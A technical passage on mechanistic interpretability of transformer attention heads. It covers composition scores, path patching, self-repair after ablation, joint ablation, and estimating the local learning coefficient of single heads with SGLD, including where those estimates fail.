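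$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\,r}\,W_{OV}^{\,h}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\,r}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{\,h}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the sender writes only along the first. If the receiver's keys use only the first dimension, the score is 1. If they use only the second, it is 0, and if they use both equally, it is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71.

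In the two-layer model, K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers fell early in training and began to rise again while the induction heads were forming. Over the same period, composition between the layer-0 multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall. This timing fits the path-patching result and lends it some support, because K-composition is computed from weights alone, while path patching measures loss on text.

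The scores are much less specific, though. Each layer-0 multigram head's scores with the layer-1 multigram heads rose and fell together, so they don't distinguish 1:5 from the others, and they don't measure anything specific to brackets. A high score also shows only that the receiver could use the sender's output. The current-token head, 0:5, whose role is still unclear, composed strongly with the layer-1 multigram heads only briefly, then much less. Composition scores are better used to choose which routes to test with path patching.

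### Choosing a route and a corrupted text

Researchers using path patching need suggestions about which heads to test, because GPT-2-small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and each receiving head has three inputs (query, key and value). They usually start from the output or from a head they already understand. They also need a corrupted text that removes the right information.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that a head's measured effect can depend on how it is corrupted. They gave GPT-2-small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to one head's input lowered this to 82.5%, and doing the same to a second head lowered it to 83.9%. When they instead replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt containing a different number, the figure stayed at about 88%. They suggest that these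 heads help the model recognise that a number came before the hyphen, without affecting which number comes next. Patching from a prompt that also contains a number would miss that role, and random noise would mix it with other effects.

A route can pass the test without being the only one. If a result is determined by a majority vote among several components, any majority is enough to reproduce it, and the test will not reveal the remaining components. Similarly, Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models and found that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so evidence that a head matters is weak evidence for any particular route from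 it.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The three name movers in GPT-2-small had the largest direct effects on the correct answer, but when Wang, Variengien and colleagues ablated them together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had large direct effects. The researchers called eight of them backup name movers, and four of these behaved much like the originals. One of the two heads that had lowered the correct name's logit now raised it. The researchers guessed that the model had learned to work with parts missing because it was trained with dropout.

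This response, now called self-repair, makes a head's ablation score smaller than the head's contribution. The direct-route test gave a larger figure for the name movers because it kept the other heads fixed.

Several studies then looked for a mechanism behind self-repair. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described how later attention layers contribute more after an ablation, which they called the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2-small that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it suppresses less once an ablation weakens that prediction. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

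Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. On their account, the components that seem to step in were already responding to the ablated component, usually by opposing it. An ordinary ablation cannot test this, because it compares only two states. They instead varied the signal gradually in four models that were judging statements true or false. They first found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict. They then scaled the signal in those neurons by $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. For each later unit $r$, they measured its contribution to the verdict, $E_r$, and fitted a straight line:

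$$E_r(\lambda)=a_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

The contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal becomes weak enough, then rise, while that of a component that always responds in proportion should change linearly with the signal. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had negative slopes, making them counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2-small's Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all as counterweights.

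This is good evidence against a sudden switch in most of these cases, although a gentle curve could also fit the intermediate points. It does not show that all self-repair works by one mechanism, because the researchers chose the units in the four larger models for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2-small did not fit.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much repair takes place. They ablated heads that retrieve the correct name and split the resulting change in the logit difference into parts:

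$$H=D-R-B-N.$$

$D$ is the direct contribution the ablation removes, and $H$ is the drop that remains at the output. $R$ is the suppression that other heads stop applying, $B$ is the net change in the remaining components, and $N$ comes from the final rescaling of the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from released suppression ($R$) and 0.51 from the remaining components ($B$). Some of that 0.51 could come from further counterweights, so the result is compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' account.

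The amount of repair depended strongly on model size. The ablations compared below remove the same direct contribution from the smallest and largest Pythia models in the study.

| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair by the rest of the model | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Drop at the output | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |
| Suppression before ablation | about 1.1 | about 0.2 |

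In the smaller model, the ablation score would suggest that the heads were slightly harmful, even though they contributed half a logit to the correct answer. Ablation scores are therefore a poor way to compare what heads contribute in models of different sizes.

### Ablating heads together

Joint ablation removes several heads in the same run, so that none of them can compensate for the loss of another. This corrects the score for heads that duplicate each other, such as those Ji and colleagues found in the first layer of Pythia-1B.

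Whether joint ablation also corrects for self-repair depends on how the repair works. Suppose a sender contributes 3 logits and a later head responds to its signal with slope $\gamma=-2$. If the later head is a pure counterweight ($a=0$), it contributes −2 normally and 0 once the sender's signal is gone. If it acts as a backup ($a=2$), it contributes 0 normally and 2 once the signal is gone.

| Intervention | Drop with a counterweight | Drop with a backup |
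|---|---|---|
| Ablate the sender alone | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate both heads | 1 | 3 |
| Ablate the sender, hold the later head at its clean output | 3 | 3 |

Ablating the sender alone gives the same score whether the later head is a backup or a counterweight. Joint ablation recovers the missing 2 logits only for the backup, because ablating a counterweight also removes its negative contribution. Path patching holds the later head fixed, so it recovers the sender's full contribution in either case. Joint ablation is still the right way to measure what the model loses without both heads.

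Removing many heads may also do general damage. To account for this, Li and Subramani ablate a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and count only the extra accuracy lost when they ablate the circuit itself. For most of their tasks, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating the random set, but for true-or-false logic problems the difference was small.

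The harder problem is choosing which heads to combine. GPT-2-small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. Testing one head at a time avoids this large search but can miss heads that matter only in combination. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes 50 sets of two or more heads that, when knocked out together, steered a model towards a chosen kind of answer. No head in any of these sets reached that target alone.

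Wang, Variengien and colleagues ran into this limit when they checked whether their circuit was complete. If it was, removing any subset of its heads should have affected the circuit alone and the whole model equally. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, the circuit and the model stayed close. They then built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most, and found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no obvious interpretation, so a researcher choosing groups by apparent function would probably not have tried them.

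## The learning coefficient of a single head

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures a property of a head's weights, unlike ablation and path patching. Many weight settings close to the trained ones give nearly the same predictions, and the LLC measures how quickly the number of such settings shrinks as the standard for "nearly the same" gets stricter.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it at a local minimum $w^*$ of the loss. Write $L(w)$ for the next-token loss averaged over the whole data distribution instead of a sample, and take a small ball $B$ around $w^*$ in which no setting has a lower loss. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the acceptable settings have the volume

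$$V(\varepsilon)=\operatorname{Vol}\{\,w\in B:\;L(w)-L(w^*)<\varepsilon\,\}.$$

Volume means length when there is one weight, area when there are two, and so on. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, the whole number $m$ is the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. When $m=1$, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify a setting that meets the smaller tolerance.

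### Small cases

Let $u$ be the distance of a single weight from its trained value. If the loss rises as $u^2$, it stays below $\varepsilon$ while $|u|<\sqrt\varepsilon$. That interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. If the loss rises as $u^4$, which is flatter near the minimum, the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$. If the weight has no effect, the loss stays below every tolerance $\varepsilon$ throughout the ball, so $\lambda=0$. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 16 cuts the interval to a quarter of its length in the quadratic case and to half in the quartic case, and leaves it unchanged when the weight has no effect.

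With two weights, the shape of the acceptable region matters too.

| Excess loss | Acceptable settings | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | A disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 |
| $u^2$, with $v$ unused | A strip along the $v$ axis | 1/2 | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | A diagonal strip | 1/2 | 1 |
| $u^2v^2$ | A cross with arms along both axes | 1/2 | 2 |

Ji and colleagues point out that in the diagonal case, an increase in $u$ cancels an equal decrease in $v$. The data fix only the sum, so there is one constraint on two weights. Inside the square from $-1$ to $1$, the area of the cross is $4\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$. The exponent is the same as for a strip, but the logarithm, which comes from the multiplicity, makes the area shrink a little more slowly as $\varepsilon$ decreases.

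If a model's loss rises quadratically along $d$ independent directions, where $d$ is the number of weights, then $\lambda=d/2$ and statisticians call the model regular. Neural networks are singular. Some changes to their weights leave the loss unchanged or raise it more slowly than quadratically, so their coefficients are lower than $d/2$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) therefore treats $2\lambda$ as an effective number of dimensions.

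### One head, one kind of text

The LLC of a whole model says nothing about any particular head. To get a coefficient for a head, Wang and colleagues hold all the other weights at their trained values. Write $h$ for the head's weights and $r$ for the rest, so that $w^*=(r^*,h^*)$, and let $L_q$ be the loss on a data distribution $q$. The volume now counts only settings of the head:

$$V_{H,q}(\varepsilon)=\operatorname{Vol}\{\,h\in B:\;L_q(r^*,h)-L_q(r^*,h^*)<\varepsilon\,\},$$

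$$\lambda(w^*;H,q)=-\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\,\log_2\frac{V_{H,q}(\varepsilon/2)}{V_{H,q}(\varepsilon)}.$$

When $q$ is the training distribution, this is the weight-refined LLC (wrLLC) of the head. The data-refined LLC (drLLC) is $\lambda(w^*;W,q')$, where $W$ contains all the model's weights and $q'$ is a distribution the researcher chooses, such as computer code. Combining the two refinements gives $\lambda(w^*;H,q')$, which measures how tightly text from $q'$ constrains the head.

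Holding the other weights fixed affects a head's learning coefficient. Suppose that $u$ belongs to one head and $v$ to another, and that the loss is $(u+v)^2$. Each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 when the other is fixed, but the two together also have a coefficient of 1/2, so the coefficients of separate heads don't always add up to the coefficient of the group.

Ji and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which two components are perfect substitutes. The output is $a+b-ab$, and both $a$ and $b$ are trained to 1. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, while setting both to zero reduces it to 0. The squared error is $u^2v^2$, where $u=a-1$ and $v=b-1$. If one component stays fixed at 1, the error is 0 whatever value the other takes, so each has a coefficient of 0 although the pair has a coefficient of 1/2. A single-head coefficient can therefore miss a head with a backup, just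 as a single-head ablation can.

The restriction can also change the shape of the loss. If the error is $(y+x^2)^2$, the two weights together have a coefficient of 1/2. With $y$ fixed at zero, the error becomes $x^4$, and the coefficient of $x$ is 1/4. Counting only the directions in which the output changes to first order would give zero for $x$, so this simpler count can't reliably replace the coefficient.

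### The 5 + x head again

The $5+x$ head, with $x$ equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, needs two weights if its output has the form $a+bx$. Training sets $a=5$ and $b=1$. Let $u=a-5$ and $v=b-1$. The mean squared error is

$$\tfrac12(u+v)^2+\tfrac12(u-v)^2=u^2+v^2,$$

so the acceptable settings form a disc and the coefficient is 1. If the constant is 50, then $u=a-50$ and the rest of the calculation is the same, so the coefficient is still 1. Zero ablation, by contrast, scored this change as an increase from 26 to 2,501.

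The coefficient depends on the number of constraints on the head, not on the size of its output or the steepness of the loss. In either case there are two constraints, because the data fix both the constant and the response to $x$. If later layers amplified every error by a factor of 100, the disc's area would be 10,000 times smaller at any given tolerance, but it would still halve whenever the tolerance halved.

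Now suppose that the data contain only texts with $x=+1$. The head's output must be 6, and any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 6 work. The error is $(u+v)^2$ and the coefficient falls to 1/2. Mean ablation would give this head a score of zero, because the mean output is also 6. The coefficient stays above zero because the weights still have to produce a 6.

Making the mixture uneven does not change the coefficient. If 99% of texts have $x=+1$, the disc becomes a long ellipse with about five times the area, but the area still shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the coefficient is still 1. Ji and colleagues prove that, in general, making each kind of text more or less common by a bounded factor leaves the coefficient unchanged. It can change when a kind of text disappears.

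The exact drLLC cannot be higher on one part of the training data than on the full data, provided that the trained weights are a minimum on each part, because a weight change that does little harm on average over all the text must also do little harm on any fixed share of it. But Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would have higher coefficients on code than on the training data, and their estimates matched this prediction. If the training data include such code, the exponent as defined cannot explain the rise. Probably either the estimates use a tolerance well above zero, where steepness matters, or the trained weights are not a minimum on code alone.

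### Free directions in a head's weights

Doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_O$, which leaves a head's output unchanged, is a special case of a general rule in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). Take any invertible matrix $G$ with $d_{\text{head}}$ rows and columns, and replace $W_V$ with $GW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OG^{-1}$. The head's output is then

$$W_OG^{-1}\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,GW_Vx_j \;=\; W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_Vx_j .$$

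The change rewrites the values in different coordinates, and the output weights convert them back. The key weights can undo a similar change to the query weights, because attention depends only on the products $q_i\cdot k_j$. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that fewer of these query–key changes are possible in models with rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key. Scaling the queries up and the keys down, or the reverse, still works. Position encoding does not affect the changes allowed in the value and output weights.

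*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) concludes that, in practice, two matrix products determine what a head does: the product of its query and key weights, and the product of its value and output weights. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), weight changes that preserve these products, together with reordering the heads, account for every pair of weight settings that give the same attention function, apart from a negligible set of exceptions.

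A head with one value weight $v$ and one output weight $o$ shows why the choice of coordinates should not affect a measure of complexity. Suppose the data require $ov=6$, so that the loss is $(ov-6)^2$. The settings with low loss form a thin band around the curve $ov=6$. The settings $v=2$, $o=3$ and $v=1$, $o=6$ compute the same function, but the total curvature of the loss is 26 at the first and 74 at the second. The coefficient is 1/2 at both. Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Such a change can stretch or squeeze the volume only by a bounded factor, which alters the constant $c$ but not the exponent.

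In a real head, only a small share of the directions in weight space are free. GPT-2-small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and heads of 64, so each head's value and output matrices together contain $2\times768\times64=98{,}304$ weights. The choice of $G$ accounts for $64^2=4{,}096$ free directions, which leaves 94,208. Even if the data determined the value–output product completely, the coefficient for these weights could be at most half of that, or 47,104. Every head in the model has the same number of these free directions, so they can't explain why one head has a higher coefficient than another.

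Differences between heads must come from the data and how much of its capacity each head uses. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) covers networks that include the product of two matrices as a special case. Suppose a head of the same size uses only 32 of its 64 dimensions and has zero weights in the others. With attention held fixed and squared error as the loss, Kurumadani's formula gives a coefficient of at most 35,840 for the value and output weights. The weights in the 32 spare dimensions add less to the coefficient because a spare value weight has no effect until the matching output weight also moves away from zero, as in the $u^2v^2$ case.

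Researchers know the exact coefficients for only a few families of models, which don't include transformers, so they estimate a head's coefficient by sampling nearby weights.

### What the coefficient means in Bayesian learning

The coefficient's theoretical importance comes from the work of Sumio Watanabe, the statistician who developed singular learning theory. Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over all weight settings and uses the data to update it, without settling on a single best setting. After $n$ data points, the probability near a minimum $w^*$ depends on a quantity called the free energy, where lower means more probable:

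$$F_n = n\,L_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on the sample, and the last term stays bounded as $n$ grows. The first term penalises poor predictions and the second penalises tightly constrained weights.

If two solutions fit the data equally well and their coefficients differ by 1, the odds favour the one with the lower coefficient by a factor that grows in proportion to $n$. With enough data, even a small difference in loss outweighs this. Suppose one solution's loss is higher by 0.001 but its coefficient is lower by 10. At 10,000 data points, the higher loss reduces its log odds by 10 and the lower coefficient raises them by 92, so it is more probable. At a million, the reduction is 1,000 and the increase is only 138, so it is less probable. Watanabe also showed that the expected error of Bayesian predictions on new data exceeds the lowest achievable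 error by $\lambda/n$, to leading order.

These theorems do not cover gradient descent, however, which is how language models learn. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) call the link between the theorems and gradient descent a hypothesis with some support. They studied small transformers that classify strings of brackets, where two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest correctly, and the other only checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. When they changed the training data in ways chosen to raise one algorithm's learning coefficient, the share of trained models that used each algorithm shifted. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a small artificial task and concerns whole models rather than single heads.

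### The coefficient as a description length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the coefficient to the cost of describing a model. Imagine a sender who wants to transmit $n$ data points to a receiver who already knows the network's architecture. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a set of predictions the network can make, then sends the data in a code based on those predictions. Better predictions shorten the second part but take longer to describe. The redundancy $R_n$ is the total length beyond what the sender would need if both sides already knew the true distribution. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code exists with

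$$R_n=\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

The proof replaces the infinite range of possible predictions with a finite grid, so that every possibility lies within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from some grid point. A grid point gets a short code if many weight settings come close to it:

$$\text{length}=\log\frac{\operatorname{Vol}(W)}{V(\varepsilon)}\approx\lambda\log\frac1\varepsilon .$$

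The best spacing is about $1/n$, because the best fit to $n$ data points is off by roughly that much. A finer grid would describe detail that the data can't support, and a coarser one would lengthen the second part of the message. Substituting $1/n$ for $\varepsilon$ gives $\lambda\log n$.

For the $5+x$ head and a million texts, this comes to about 20 bits. Because the error is squared, the sender needs to specify $a$ and $b$ only to about one part in a thousand, which takes about 10 bits each. If every text has $x=+1$, 10 bits are enough, since only the sum $a+b$ matters.

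Urdshals and colleagues also compared estimated coefficients with how coarsely they could round a model's weights before its loss rose by 0.5. Across Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, checkpoints with higher estimates needed finer rounding, with a close linear fit over much of training. Some correlation is likely anyway because both quantities tend to rise during training, and the fits left out some checkpoints. The comparison used whole models, so it does not test the coefficients of single heads.

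The theorem makes strong assumptions. The data points must be independent draws from one distribution. Successive tokens are not, though Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full-length chunk of text as one data point. Some weight setting must reproduce the true distribution exactly, and no outcome may have a probability below a fixed minimum. The theorem also applies to the coefficient of the model as a whole. For a particular minimum such as $w^*$, Urdshals and colleagues give only a less formal argument.

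Applying these results to a head requires treating it as the entire model and holding the rest of the network fixed. The description length is then the amount of information needed to describe the head to someone who already has all the other weights. Adjusting one head is very unlikely to reproduce the true distribution of text. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which the trained head reproduces exactly. Their coefficient therefore describes what it takes to preserve the model's current behaviour, including its mistakes.

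Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorems give the length of a description, not its content. A head that outputs $5+x$ and one that outputs $5+z$, where $z$ marks some unrelated feature of the text, both have a coefficient of 1 if each feature is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Wang and colleagues found almost identical wrLLCs for their two induction heads, although one is more involved in code-like patterns. A low coefficient is especially ambiguous because it could belong to a head that follows a simple rule, a head whose output the model ignores, or a head with a perfect substitute.

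## Estimating the coefficient and where estimates fail

A head in Pythia-1B has 2,097,920 weights, too many to measure the volume of low-loss settings directly. Researchers instead sample weight settings near the trained ones and average their loss. Lau and colleagues made this method practical for neural networks.

To see why an average loss can reveal an exponent, write $K(w)=L(w)-L(w^*)$ for the excess loss and draw settings with probability proportional to $e^{-\tau K(w)}$. The number $\tau$ is the inverse temperature, and a larger $\tau$ favours low-loss settings more strongly. If the volume law is $V(\varepsilon)=c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, the volume of settings whose excess loss is close to $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The average excess loss is then

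$$\mathbb{E}[K]=\frac{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-\tau\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-\tau\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}=\frac{\lambda}{\tau},$$

so multiplying it by $\tau$ gives the coefficient. For a single weight with excess loss $u^2$ and $\tau=100$, the draws follow a bell curve with variance 0.005. The average of $u^2$ is therefore 0.005, and the estimate is $100\times0.005=1/2$, as it should be.

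For a single head, with the other weights fixed at $r^*$ as before, Wang and colleagues compute

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(r^*,h)\big]-\ell_n(r^*,h^*)\Big).$$

Here $n\beta$ takes the place of $\tau$, with $n$ the number of data points. The average is over settings drawn from the localized posterior,

$$p(h)\;\propto\;\exp\Big\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(r^*,h)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert h-h^*\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

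The second term in the exponent pulls the samples towards the trained weights. Without it, the samples could drift along flat directions into regions unrelated to the trained head. For a data-refined coefficient, the researcher computes $\ell_n$ on the chosen text.

### Sampling one head's weights

The usual sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Write $u=h-h^*$ for the head's displacement from its trained weights. Each update is

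$$u_{s+1}=u_s-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla\ell_B(u_s)+\gamma u_s\Big]+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_s ,$$

where $\ell_B$ is the loss on a small batch of texts and $\xi_s$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the term with $\gamma$ pulls them back to their trained values, and the noise keeps them moving. With small enough steps and a long enough run, the chain should visit settings about as often as the localized posterior prescribes. The theorems behind this assume, for example, a shrinking step size, and Urdshals and colleagues point out that some of their conditions fail for some neural networks.

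To sample a single head, the researcher applies both the gradient step and the noise only to that head's weights. Ji and colleagues vary the head's parts of the four weight matrices and its query, key and value biases, but keep the output bias fixed because all heads in a layer share it. The loss is still computed using the whole model.

| Setting | What it controls | Risk if too low | Risk if too high |
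|---|---|---|---|
| Step size $\eta$ | The size of each update | The chain barely leaves its starting point | The weights diverge |
| Inverse temperature $n\beta$ | The pull of the loss | The loss hardly affects the draws | Steep directions require tiny steps |
| Localization $\gamma$ | The pull towards the trained weights | The chain wanders off | The weights hardly move, whatever the loss |
| Chains | The number of separate runs | Disagreement between runs goes unnoticed | Extra computation |
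| Draws | The number of settings recorded per run | The average reflects the starting point | Extra computation |

Suppose a researcher samples a head of the two-layer model with $\eta=0.001$, $\gamma=200$, four chains of 200 draws, and $n\beta=30$, the inverse temperature that Wang and colleagues used. Leaving out the loss for a moment, each weight follows

$$u_{s+1}=0.9\,u_s+0.032\,\xi_s .$$

Its variance $v$ settles where $v=0.81v+0.001$, so $v\approx0.0053$ and the typical displacement is about 0.07. The weight gets almost that far in ten updates. The noise and the localization term alone therefore move every weight by about 0.07, even weights that have no effect on the predictions.

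In a direction where the loss has curvature $\mu$, the typical displacement falls to about $1/\sqrt{30\mu+200}$. The loss constrains the weights as strongly as the localization term only when $\mu$ reaches 6.7. In flatter directions, the researcher's choice of localization strength $\gamma$ affects how far the weights move more than the data does.

### A soft count of curved directions

Suppose that the trained weights are a minimum and the loss near them is exactly quadratic. With suitably chosen axes, the excess loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i\mu_iu_i^2$, where $\mu_i$ is the curvature along axis $i$. The localized posterior is then a bell curve along each axis with variance $1/(\tau\mu_i+\gamma)$. Averaging $\tfrac12\mu_iu_i^2$ over it, multiplying by $\tau$ and adding up the axes gives

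$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{\tau\mu_i}{\tau\mu_i+\gamma}.$$

A flat direction adds nothing, a very steep one adds almost 1/2, and a direction with $\mu_i=\gamma/\tau$ adds 1/4. The formula is a soft count of the curved directions, and Ji and colleagues identify it as half the "effective number of well-determined parameters" that David MacKay defined in 1992.

At a small inverse temperature, $\gamma$ dominates every denominator, and the estimate becomes

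$$\hat\lambda\approx\frac{\tau}{2\gamma}\sum_i\mu_i .$$

The sum of the curvatures is the trace of the loss's second-derivative matrix. When the loss is the KL divergence from the model's own predictions, this sum is the Fisher trace, so the estimate is the Fisher trace times a constant. At a large inverse temperature, each curved direction counts in full, however small its curvature, and the estimate approaches half the number of curved directions, which is the true coefficient for a quadratic loss.

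Changing the temperature can reverse the order of two heads. Suppose head A has 10 curved directions with curvature 2,000 each, head B has 1,000 curved directions with curvature 10 each, and $\gamma=200$.

| Inverse temperature | Estimate for head A | Estimate for head B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 300 |
| Limit of very large values | 5 | 500 |

At the lowest setting, head A scores twice as high as head B because its total curvature is twice as large, but in the limit, head B scores a hundred times as high as head A because it has a hundred times as many constrained directions.

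The estimate also depends on how the weights represent the function, although the coefficient does not. In the earlier example of a head whose value and output weights must multiply to 6, two equivalent settings had curvatures of 26 and 74 but the same coefficient, 1/2. With $\tau=30$ and $\gamma=200$, the soft count is 0.40 for the first setting and 0.46 for the second.

Ji and colleagues computed the soft count for all 144 components of Pythia-1B over a wide range of temperatures. Up to $\tau/\gamma\approx10$, the count was proportional to the Fisher trace. At the final checkpoint, the median component's count was 58% of the value this proportionality would give at $\tau/\gamma=1{,}000$, 28% at 10,000 and 4% at a million. The count never levelled off, and near the top of the range it still roughly quadrupled with every tenfold increase in $\tau/\gamma$, because the curvatures run from large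 to tiny without a gap. No temperature in this range separates the constrained directions from the free ones, so the researchers could not assign the coefficient a single final value.

### What the estimates can be trusted for

Wang and colleagues state two main limits on their estimates. First, the method assumes that the trained weights are a local minimum of the loss, which nobody can confirm in practice and which is unlikely at checkpoints in the middle of training. Second, the true coefficients of transformers are unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against them.

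If the weights are not at a minimum, the estimate can even be negative. Suppose a single weight has loss $\tfrac12(u-b)^2$, so that the real minimum is a distance $b$ from the starting point. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, the estimator gives

$$0.065-3.66\,b^2 .$$

The true coefficient is 1/2. If $b=0.2$, the estimate is about $-0.08$, because some draws land closer to the real minimum and have a lower loss than the starting point. Even when $b=0$, the estimate is only 0.065, because the localization term is much stronger than the loss.

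The estimator can be accurate for deep linear networks, which multiply matrices without nonlinear steps and whose coefficients are known mathematically. For Pythia models with millions to billions of weights, Urdshals and colleagues obtained whole-model estimates in the hundreds, which they describe as unrealistic. The soft count suggests a partial explanation, since at their settings, $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, any direction with curvature below 10 contributes less than half its full share.

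The estimates change with the choice of temperature, although in theory multiplying by $n\beta$ should cancel its effect. Theory supports setting $\beta=1/\log n$, but Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates with that value. They therefore use fixed settings and compare checkpoints of a single model, assuming that the temperature affects all the checkpoints in much the same way.

Wang and colleagues trust the estimates to rank heads by their true coefficients more than they trust the values themselves. Some of Ji and colleagues' checks support this. In their large SGLD sweep of Pythia-1B, averaging over only the last 60 updates of each chain instead of all of them raised the estimates by a median factor of 1.89, but the two component rankings had a correlation of 0.994. With a different sampler, halving or doubling the inverse temperature or the spread of the weights also left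 the ranking of 18 components almost unchanged.

The ranking was less stable when the units of the noise changed. One ranking of the 144 components used noise of the same absolute size in every weight, and the other used noise proportional to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 on artificial bracket sequences and 0.56 on brackets in natural text. A ranking of heads can therefore be highly repeatable with one choice of units and still depend on that choice. It is good evidence about which heads are more sensitive to a given kind of noise, but weaker evidence about the order of their true coefficients.

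### How far the chains move in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested directly whether SGLD chains stay close enough to the trained weights for the estimate to describe the trained model. They ran two chains for each of four heads, one MLP block and the full model at each of four checkpoints, which gave 48 endpoints per group of settings. The loss counted only positions in a bracket sequence where the next token was a closing bracket.

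They also defined a region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Inside it, the KL divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02, the loss changes by at most 0.1, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half the typical size of its weights.

| Settings | Median displacement, relative to typical weight size | Median KL divergence | Endpoints inside the region |
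|---|---|---|---|
| Original sweep, $n\beta=1.77$, almost no localization | 4.76 | 3.28 | 0 of 48 |
| Standard, $\eta=10^{-5}$, $n\beta=636$ | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0 of 48 |
| Standard, $\eta=10^{-5}$, $n\beta=1{,}700$ | 2.96 | 2.24 | 0 of 48 |
| Standard, $\eta=10^{-4}$, $n\beta=636$ | 6.88 | 3.20 | 0 of 48 |
| Standard, $\eta=10^{-4}$, $n\beta=1{,}700$ | 6.88 | 3.53 | 0 of 48 |
| Very strong localization, $\gamma=10^6$ | 0.08 | 0.00016 | 48 of 48 |

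The standard settings, with $\gamma=100$, come from a widely used software library for these estimates. The displacement was the same at both inverse temperatures because the noise almost entirely determined it. In the original sweep, the full model's loss at the final checkpoint rose from 1.38 to an average of 10.56. A model that gave all 50,304 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.83, so little of the trained model was left to measure.

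Under the standard settings, the estimates were negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 cases. With the smaller step size, the medians were −172 and −544. The gradient was tiny compared with the noise in any one update, but its direction stayed consistent across updates, so the chains gradually fine-tuned the model on the bracket sequences. At the final checkpoint, with $n\beta=636$, the full model's loss on the closing brackets fell from 1.38 to 0.81.

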